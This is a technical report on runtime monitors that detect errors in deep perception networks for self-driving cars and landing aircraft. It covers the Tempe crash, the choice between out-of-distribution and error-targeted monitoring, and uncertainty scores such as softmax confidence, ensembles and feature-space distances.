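# Detecting errors in deep perception networks: binary alarms and graded uncertainty

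## What a perception monitor does

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images or lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses), into a description of the scene, such as an object's class, its position or a box around it. Self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots use such networks, and all of them sometimes get the scene wrong. A monitor runs beside the network during operation and assesses whether the rest of the system should rely on the network's current output. Some monitors give a yes-or-no alarm, while others report a graded uncertainty, such as the probability that the output is wrong. Researchers have built many monitors of both kinds, but it is much less clear how much either kind helps with errors that nobody foresaw.

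### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

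The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds to impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane |
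| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

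The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Yet its log shows an object's label switching between vehicle and unknown several times in about a second. Real objects do not change like this, and nothing in the car could act on the sign of trouble. A component that checked for such changes could have raised an alarm about three seconds before impact, with about 60 metres left. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop. This calculation was made in hindsight, and one crash cannot show how often the same component would have raised an alarm for a harmless parked van.

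Perception was also only one of the layers that failed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In the company's own simulation, the newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact would have occurred and braked in time, though a crash that has already been studied is an easy test for such software.

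### Network, features and confidence

A perception network f takes an input x, such as a camera image. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes f as a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, so a network with three layers is f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). The numbers passed between layers are the network's internal features. Early features stay close to the raw image, and later ones carry more of the network's interpretation of it.

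A network that sorts objects into classes first computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle become confidence values of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, which look like probabilities.

Using the top value as the monitor has two problems. First, softmax only rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and nothing in that step makes 0.94 mean "right 94 times in 100". Second, softmax divides all the confidence among the classes the network knows, leaving none for the possibility that x shows something else.

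Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showing it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network named a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. A monitor that accepted everything above 0.95 would have let all of these errors through. This is a toy network, so the 40% doesn't indicate the rate for a modern driving system, but the mechanism is the same in any network that ends in softmax. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman found in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that researchers working with confidence values put more effort into making the values realistic than into monitoring.

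### Why testing beforehand is not enough

If confidence misleads, the developer could try to find the errors by testing the system before it goes on the road. Testing is indispensable, but it has limits that more testing does not remove. Ferreira and colleagues name two. A network learns from examples, so there is no written definition of "pedestrian" to check it against. And no test set can cover all the different images that can arise within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is specified to work. Tests on stored data can also make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, consider it impractical to retrain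 systems already in use each time a new error appears.

Tempe is a mixed example of this. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars drove themselves. The developers had left this situation out of the design even though it was not rare.

Problems continue to surface after deployment at a much larger scale. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling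 incidents*, 2026). A car can enter a closed lane because its perception missed the cones or because its planning software responded badly to them. A perception monitor could help only with the missed cones.

### What the monitor can watch

A monitor for ordinary software can often compare the system's state with a rule, but a perception monitor cannot. To establish that the network overlooked a pedestrian, it would first have to establish that a pedestrian was there, which is the network's own task. Cheng and colleagues list the ways a detector can be wrong: it can overlook an object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong class or size. None of these errors can be observed directly at run time, so every monitor relies on indirect evidence.

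Schotschneider and colleagues sort that evidence by where the monitor looks.

- **The input x.** Water droplets on the lens or an abnormally dark image can give a problem away before the network has computed anything. Subtler oddities tend to slip past.
- **The internal features.** A monitor can record which patterns of activity occurred during training and object to a new one. This goes deeper, but often costs a lot of computation.
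- **The output f(x).** Low confidence is one sign, and so is a flickering label like the one in Tempe. These checks are cheap, and they suffer from the network's habit of being confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

A second sensor can also serve as a check. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a camera network's map of a scene with lidar measurements of it. This works for checking shape and distance, but much less well for checking what an object is.

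Most of these monitors are separate from the network and leave it unchanged, so another team can add one later without retraining the network or affecting an existing approval. Other designs train the network to estimate its own uncertainty, so any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole network.

### An alarm or a number

A monitor usually reduces its evidence, whatever the source, to a single error score. A higher score means the network's output is more suspect. Suppose the network draws a box around a cyclist ahead, and the monitor gives that box an error score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

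A binary monitor compares the score of 0.3 with a threshold. The output passes if the threshold is 0.5, but the monitor raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.2. The rest of the system receives only the decision to accept or reject, so with a threshold of 0.5 it cannot distinguish a score of 0.3 from one of 0.49.

A graded monitor passes the 0.3 on to the planning software, which might slow the car a little and leave the cyclist more room, without treating the detection as worthless. For an estimated position, the graded output could be an interval instead, such as 12 metres ahead, give or take half a metre. Graded output keeps more information than a binary alarm, but the score has to meet a stricter requirement. If 0.3 is to mean a 30% chance of error, about three in ten of the outputs with that score must be wrong, a property called calibration. A raw error score may not be calibrated,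 and may indicate only that this output is more suspect than one that scored 0.2. The planner must still make a yes-or-no decision, because at some value the car has to brake.

### Misses and false alarms

A binary monitor fails when it misses an error or raises a false alarm on a correct output. The miss rate is the share of all errors that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of all correct outputs that raise one.

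If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Yet 95 of its 135 alarms are false, because correct outputs are so much more common than errors. On a camera network that processes ten images a second, a 10% false alarm rate produces about one false alarm every second. A car that braked for each of them would be unusable. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Uber's one-second delay was a crude response to the same problem, though the doubtful signal there was the car's detection of a hazard, not a judgement about its perception.

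Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and has a monitor, called a "degradation detection system", to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough. In March 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an engineering analysis of whether this monitor detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver in time. The analysis follows a preliminary evaluation that NHTSA began in October 2024 after four crashes. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, NHTSA now has reports of nine incidents that may be related, one of them fatal, and in several of the crashes it reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update to the monitor might have made a difference in three of the incidents, according to Tesla's analysis.

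Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* treats the failure to warn as established and puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still calls it a "potential failure".

### Fallback

An alarm protects people only if it triggers a fallback, which is what the system does when it does not trust the perception output. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors stop at raising the alarm. In principle, the system could switch to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect network. Such a controller is hard to build for a car that navigates by camera, so the usual choices are handing over to a human driver or braking hard. A handover is dangerous when the driver has no time to react, and an emergency stop can be dangerous on a motorway. Yatbaz and colleagues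 tie the choice to the level of automation. At Level 3, where a driver must stand ready, the alarm can trigger a handover. At Level 4, where the car has to cope alone, it can trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a safe stop.

Delay leaves less time for all of these. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second, so if a monitor needs half a second to gather evidence, the car travels ten metres before the monitor can raise an alarm. In the Tempe crash the fallback was a person, and the alert reached her when the car was about four metres from impact.

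### Where the errors come from

Schotschneider and colleagues trace perception errors to three broad causes. First, the network can make a mistake on an input drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Even the best image classifiers that Ferreira and colleagues listed in 2024 got about one in eleven pictures wrong on the standard ImageNet test. Second, the input can be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, as when a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs. Third, somebody can manipulate the input on purpose, for example by painting lines on the road that the network mistakes for lane markings.

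A monitor that is good at one of these may be poor at another, and Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers them all. A network can also process an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a normal one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors.

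## Deciding which errors the monitor must catch

Unfamiliar inputs and errors are not the same thing, so the developer of a monitor has to decide what it should reject. The three candidates are inputs from outside the specified operating conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the network is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that different research communities have pursued each of these largely in isolation.

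### Conditions, familiarity and correctness

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under its specified conditions, which for a car might be certain roads, speeds and weather. Dario and colleagues work with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with the usual markings, and an aircraft no more than 3 nautical miles out and no more than 4 degrees off to the side. Engineers can write such conditions as rules, then verify and certify a monitor that applies them. But the monitor needs a measurement for each rule. Dario and colleagues had no weather data, so their monitor could check the aircraft's position and attitude but not the daylight.

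The ODD's boundary matters because a developer's safety claims apply only inside it, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. But an ODD monitor offers no protection against errors that occur inside the boundary. On the night of the Tempe crash, Uber's car was on a route that the fleet drove routinely, so a check on place, speed and weather would probably have found nothing wrong.

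An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data instead. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how this differs from an ODD check. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but if only a few training images contain it, the network may never learn it. The network can also fail to learn a sign that the data do contain, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. An ODD monitor should reject only the Chinese sign, while an OOD monitor should also reject the rare European sign, but not the one that the network failed to learn because of this tuning.

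The remaining option is to target the errors themselves. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this was always the real goal and that novelty was only a proxy for it. They call an input on which the network is wrong out-of-model-scope (OMS).

### The scope of a model

Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for input x. The scope of a network f is the set of inputs that it gets right:

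D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor accepts exactly these inputs and rejects all others. With 0 for accept and 1 for reject, it is

m*_f(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise.

The ideal OOD monitor has the same form, with D_f replaced by the set of inputs from the training distribution. This definition does not depend on the network f, so two networks with the same training data have the same ideal OOD monitor, even though they may fail on different images and need different OMS monitors.

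Nobody can build the ideal OMS monitor, since it would have to know Ω(x) on the road. But on a labelled test set, the developer knows both the network's answer and the right one, so they can work out what the ideal monitor would have done. Guérin and colleagues therefore treat OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating the same monitor. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) also proposes targeting whatever the deployed model cannot predict correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, adopts the OMS target too.

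In this report, OMS always means that the network is wrong, but other papers use the term differently. Dario and colleagues apply it to any monitor that reads the network's internal features or outputs, reasoning that an anomaly there could come from a strange input or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features the network's answer should be based on. Such an input will often lead to an error, but the definition doesn't require one.

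### Four images

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They brightened the test images step by step and recorded how a network classified them. Their examples include both familiar and unfamiliar images, with right and wrong classifications of each.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | an ordinary photo of a cat, labelled cat | an ordinary photo of a frog, misclassified |
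| **Unfamiliar** | the cat photo, heavily brightened, still labelled cat | a photo of a ship, heavily brightened, labelled plane |

Both ideal monitors accept the ordinary cat and reject the brightened ship. They disagree about the other two images. The ideal OOD monitor rejects the brightened cat, so the system loses a correct answer, and accepts the frog, so an error goes undetected. If the object belongs to none of the network's classes, the lower left cell is empty, because every answer the network can give is wrong.

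It is also hard to say how much brightening makes an image "unfamiliar". The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of brightening. At the mildest level, the images look different from the training data but the network still classifies four out of five correctly, and nothing about the images themselves determines whether they count as OOD.

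Guérin and colleagues consider the OMS target free of this ambiguity, which is true only when people agree on the right answer. They ask whether the brightest version of a dog photo still shows a dog. If nobody can tell, Ω(x) is as unclear as the edge of the distribution. Still, such images are a much smaller problem than having to draw a line through every gradual change in light or weather.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

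To find out how much the choice matters, Guérin and colleagues tested what a flawless OOD monitor would achieve. They used three sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained classes absent from the network's training data, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, altered slightly to fool a network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those images and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

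Such a monitor should do best on unknown classes, because the network misclassifies every OOD image in that case. Its median miss rate was still above 7%, because it accepted every error on familiar images. On altered and adversarial images, its miss rate was higher and it also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% figure depends on the mix of images, and the mix in these tests favors the OOD monitor. A network that gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, like the one in the brightness example, would make 10,630 errors on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of unknown classes. A perfect OOD monitor would miss 630 of them, or about 6%. With the same 10,000 familiar images but only 100 of unknown classes, it would miss 630 of 730 errors, or 86%. On a road where novel objects are rare, perfect novelty detection could leave most perception errors undetected.

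Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether the target was errors or OOD images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the feature values that occurred in training and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing a score, was also clearer when the target was errors. A developer who chose a monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore easily choose the wrong one. For the five monitors that need a threshold, the comparison used the best value in hindsight, so the ranking reflects ideal settings that a deployed system will not have.

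The choice of target also affects how the developer builds the monitor. Most monitors learn what "normal" looks like from the network's training images, but the network misclassifies some of these (127 of 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 network). Those 127 images are normal by definition for an OOD monitor, but an OMS monitor should reject them. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out of the monitor's training data, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

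### Reasons to reject unfamiliar inputs anyway

Some researchers argue that a monitor should reject an unusual input even when the network answers correctly. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether monitors could detect images with ink on the skin. Ink can hide the details on which a diagnosis depends, so a correct answer may be a coincidence. Anthony and colleagues argue that a doctor should not rely on such an answer, so a monitor should reject it. Dario and colleagues describe the same policy for aviation as a precautionary principle, and accept that it will discard many good outputs when images are corrupted.

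A covariate shift changes how familiar things look, as fog or a different camera does, while a semantic shift introduces things that were absent from training. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes the opposing view that a monitor should reject only semantic shift, because treating every covariate shift as OOD contradicts the aim of building networks that generalise. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), defines OOD as whatever the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to, which leaves the developer to decide which shifts count.

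Part of this dispute disappears when the inputs are considered in groups. A network that guesses between malignant and benign is right about half the time, and no monitor can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Even someone who cares only about errors would therefore reject the whole group, because nothing else stops the errors. Half of those rejections are then counted as false alarms under OMS, which makes a sensible monitor look wasteful. The remaining disagreement is about groups where the network is mostly right, such as the mildly brightened photographs, where rejecting everything unfamiliar discards four correct answers for each error it stops. That may be worthwhile in a landing aircraft that can go around, but much less so in a car that would have to brake on a motorway.

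A developer who wants to reject only new kinds of object may not be able to. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports a test of seven detection methods on images of new classes and images of familiar classes under altered conditions. Whenever a method rejected a large share of the new-class images, it also rejected a large share of the altered images that the network had classified correctly.

Detectors built on a classifier may not measure novelty well either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two were nearly alike. A common score based on distance between features ranked a dog as more suspect than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, when chance would give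 50%. This is a failure of the monitor under either target, because any label the network gives a dog is wrong.

Li and colleagues also object that such detectors flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous. This is a fault in a novelty detector but useful in an error monitor, because a network is likely to be wrong about ambiguous images. By contrast, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes detectors that can distinguish truly OOD images from familiar ones that the network misclassified. This helps with detecting novelty, but it means that familiar errors get lower scores, and a threshold set to catch novel inputs may miss those errors.

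Correctness is a better target than novelty for a monitor that decides whether to trust an output. The argument for precaution is best treated as a reason to reject whole groups of inputs with high or unknown error rates. Novelty still matters in testing. Ferreira and colleagues favour judging monitors by the errors they catch, but still want the test set to cover every threat from the safety analysis, including new objects, altered conditions and attacks.

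### Writing the label for boxes and positions

In classification, an output is correct if the class is correct. For other tasks, someone has to decide how far an output can be from the truth before it counts as an error, and that decision determines the scope of the model.

The boxes an object detector draws almost never match the true ones exactly. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 60 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a strip 45 pixels wide and together span 75 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. This detection is correct at the common threshold of 0.5, but it is an error at 0.7, the threshold Dario and colleagues use because landing an aircraft demands more precision.

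A predicted box that matches no real object is a false box, and a real object that matches no predicted box is a missed object. A box placed too badly to match its object therefore counts as both errors. The number of errors also depends on the detector's confidence threshold, below which it discards boxes. Raising the threshold removes false boxes but creates missed objects, so changing it changes which errors the monitor has to find.

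A monitor that gives one verdict per image needs one label per image. Dario and colleagues count the whole image as wrong if it contains any false box or missed object. This works for their test images, which each show exactly one runway, but it works badly for busy streets. If a detector handles each of 20 objects correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in only 36% of images. An ideal monitor would then have to reject nearly two images in three, many of them for an error on something as minor as a parked car far down the road.

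The alternative is to label and score each box separately, but then missed objects receive no score. The OMS monitor of Dario and colleagues examines the features of each detected box, so if the detector overlooks the runway, the monitor has nothing to examine. The same is true of any monitor that checks only the list of detections. A check over time can help if an object was detected earlier and then disappeared from the output, but not if the detector never found it. To catch these misses, a monitor has to use the image, the features of the whole scene or another sensor. Some monitors are built for this purpose, such as KGFP, which predicts missed people.

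Objects outside the detector's classes are harder still. If the annotators drew boxes only around objects in those classes, a dog on the road has no true box, and the image counts as correct even when the detector ignores the dog. The OMS target is supposed to cover every error, but it can only cover errors that can be identified from the labels. Test sets for unforeseen errors therefore need labels for objects outside the network's classes.

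For a position estimate, the label needs an error bound ε. The output counts as correct if it lies within ε of the true position, so the scope becomes

D_f = {x : ‖f(x) − Ω(x)‖ ≤ ε}

The bound should depend on how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the corners of a runway in an image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The median error on their test images was 1.9 pixels, so a bound of two pixels would put only slightly more than half of the images within the network's scope, and a small change to the bound could relabel many of them. The mean error was 4.4 pixels because a minority of images had very large errors. In many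 of those images, the runway was hidden or partly out of the frame.

### Weighting errors by harm

These labels treat all errors alike, although most perception errors hurt nobody. At 45 mph, a car whose camera network processes ten images a second travels two metres per image. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, a pedestrian missed in one image at 200 metres will appear in about 80 more before it has to brake, while one missed at 45 metres will appear in only two more.

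Ferreira and colleagues cite Dreossi and colleagues, who searched for the speeds and distances at which an obstacle detector's error would make a car violate its safety requirement, and found that only some combinations did. Salay and colleagues started from the type of error and traced what the car would do after each possible misclassification and how severe the result would be. Suppose an emergency braking system stops for pedestrians but only slows a little for moving vehicles. Labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle could then be fatal, while confusing a van with a lorry would not change how the car responds. Ferreira and colleagues consider this a promising way to set requirements for monitors, but found no monitor that used it.

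Only a limited number of false alarms is tolerable, and weights let a developer use them to catch the errors that matter. But the weights come from a hazard analysis, which contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. If the analysis left out jaywalkers, as Uber's software did, the weights would give little importance to a mislabelled object in the middle of the road. A cautious developer would give full weight to any error whose consequences are unknown, and lower it only with evidence that the error is harmless.

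A binary label is easier to defend because it needs no judgement about severity, and miss rates and false alarm rates can be calculated by counting. But it discards the size of the error. With a bound of two pixels, a runway corner off by 2.1 pixels gets the same label as one off by 60, and a box with an IoU of 0.69 may count the same as no box. A monitor trained on such labels can at best estimate how likely the network's output is to fail the threshold. To estimate how far off the output is, the monitor needs labels that record the distance in pixels or metres, or the harm the error could do.

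## Choosing a signal that needs no examples of errors

Error labels let a developer test a monitor, but they are a weak basis for building one. A well-trained network makes few errors on the data its developers hold, and these may not resemble the errors it will make on the road. Many monitors therefore compute their error score from the network and its ordinary training data, without any examples of errors. The developer still needs some data to choose an alarm threshold.

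### Scores from the output

The cheapest score reuses the softmax values that a classifier computes anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2016. If p_c is the softmax value for class c, the error score is

1 − max p_c

MSP ignores how the remaining confidence is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes this into account:

H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c

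Entropy is 0 when one class has all the confidence. With three classes, it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when all three have equal confidence.

Both scores depend only on the differences between the raw scores, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves softmax unchanged. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, also reflects how large the raw scores z_c are:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_c)

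High raw scores give low energy, which counts as a sign of familiarity. The table shows all three scores for three images, along with each image's raw scores for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle.

| Image | Raw scores | Softmax | 1 − MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.27 | −4.07 |
| Faint | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.27 | −1.07 |
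| Ambiguous | 4, 3.8, 0 | 0.544, 0.446, 0.010 | 0.456 | 0.74 | −4.61 |

For the clear image, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.07. The faint image has less evidence for every class, but its MSP and entropy are the same as the clear image's. Energy ranks the faint image as the most suspect of the three. However, the network is most likely to get the ambiguous image wrong, and energy ranks that image as the least suspect because two high raw scores produce a larger sum than one high score does. MSP and entropy are therefore better suited to detecting confusion between known classes, and energy to detecting inputs that resemble none of them.

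All three take only a few operations per class, and all fail when the network is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on trucks, so no threshold could have separated the two. They also found this problem in 14 large networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which they tested on three sets of unfamiliar images. On average, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

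Some variants increase the differences between outputs. Dividing the raw scores by a constant T before softmax spreads the confidence more evenly. With T = 3, the clear image's confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.61. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier that had been so confident about clothing. With T = 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, they could filter out much of the clothing and still accept the digits. The ODIN method adds a small change to the input to raise the top class's score, assuming that familiar images respond more strongly. Computing this change requires a gradient, and therefore an extra backward and forward pass through the network. Generalised entropy amplifies small departures from full confidence by replacing the entropy formula with Σ p_c^γ (1 − p_c)^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

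### Noise and ignorance

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) use handwritten digits to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty in a network. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input. For example, some digits could be either a 1 or a 4, and no amount of training would reveal which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's ignorance. For example, a Roman IV is clear to a person, but a network trained only on Arabic numerals has never learned it. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while reducing aleatoric uncertainty takes a better input, such as a sharper image.

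A single softmax output mixes the two. A deep ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can help separate them, because the networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Gal and colleagues proposed leaving dropout on during operation and running the same image through the network many times.

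Suppose M networks, or M dropout passes, give the predictions p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. Their total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The average entropy of the individual predictions measures noise. The remainder I, called the mutual information, measures disagreement between the networks and so represents ignorance. If two networks both give pedestrian and bicycle 0.5 each, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is noise. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction and the total entropy stay the same, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 is ignorance.

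The total matters more than the split for an alarm, because an answer can be wrong for either reason. The split is more useful to the developer, who can use it to see whether more training data would help.

Dropout adds almost nothing to the training effort, whereas an ensemble multiplies it. Weiss and Tonella rate both as computationally demanding at run time. A camera network that processes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds per image, so 20 sequential dropout passes could take at most 5 milliseconds each. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of a single network.

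Both methods fail when the networks share a mistake. Because they learn from the same data, they can all label a dog a truck. Li and colleagues add that ignorance in this sense shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the model can still encounter unfamiliar classes. They tested this with a classifier for planes, dogs and trucks, using many plausible versions of its last layer instead of one. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar classes, until it was about as poor as a single network. The versions shared all their earlier layers, so the networks in a full ensemble could have disagreed more.

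For a position or distance, the network can predict its own variance. It outputs an estimate μ and a spread σ, and training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

where y is the true value. If the estimate is off by 2 pixels, this comes to 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4. The best σ matches the size of the actual error, so the network learns to report a large spread on images where it tends to be far off. This costs almost nothing at run time, but the developer has to build it into the network and retrain.

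The predicted σ can be too small because the network learns it from its errors on training images, which are usually smaller than its errors on new ones. Valentin and colleagues' runway network was off by an average of 1.6 pixels in training and 4.4 in testing. It did not predict a variance, but if it had, it would have learned to expect the smaller errors. Training also does not determine σ for unfamiliar scenes. An ensemble of such networks helps somewhat, because its total variance is the average σ² plus the variance of the μ values, which can grow when the networks disagree.

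### Boxes and distances in feature space

Other scores compare the network's internal features for a new image with those it produced on the training images. For example, suppose two neurons gave the values (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4) on four training images of pedestrians, and give A = (1, 4) and B = (4.5, 4.5) on two new images. The two values tend to rise together in the training images. A breaks this pattern, while B continues it slightly beyond the training values.

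**Box abstraction** records the lowest and highest value of each neuron and adds a small margin δ. With δ = 0.2, both neurons get the interval from 0.8 to 4.2. The monitor accepts A, which lies inside the box, and raises an alarm for B, which lies outside. The check takes two comparisons per neuron. Outside-the-Box, which did well at catching errors in the tests by Guérin and colleagues, is a monitor of this type.

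The box accepts A because it checks each neuron separately. As one remedy, Cheng and colleagues describe grouping the training values and drawing a box around each group. If (1, 1) and (2, 3) form one group and (3, 2) and (4, 4) the other, A falls outside both boxes. Another problem is that a single odd training image can stretch an interval, and adding more images can never narrow it.

Unlike other scores, a box can support a safety proof. An engineer may be able to prove that no feature values inside the box lead to an unsafe output from the remaining layers. The monitor then checks during operation that the values are inside the box. Such a proof is much easier than one that starts from the pixels, but it doesn't cover the earlier layers. If those layers miss a pedestrian, the features may look like those of an empty road.

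**The Mahalanobis distance** takes into account how neurons vary together. Lee and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2018. If h is the vector of features, the score is

min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the features vary, separately and together. In the example, the average is (2.5, 2.5), each neuron has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1. Each training image then scores 2, B scores 3.6, and A scores 18. The Mahalanobis distance thus treats A as far more suspect than B, the opposite of the single box.

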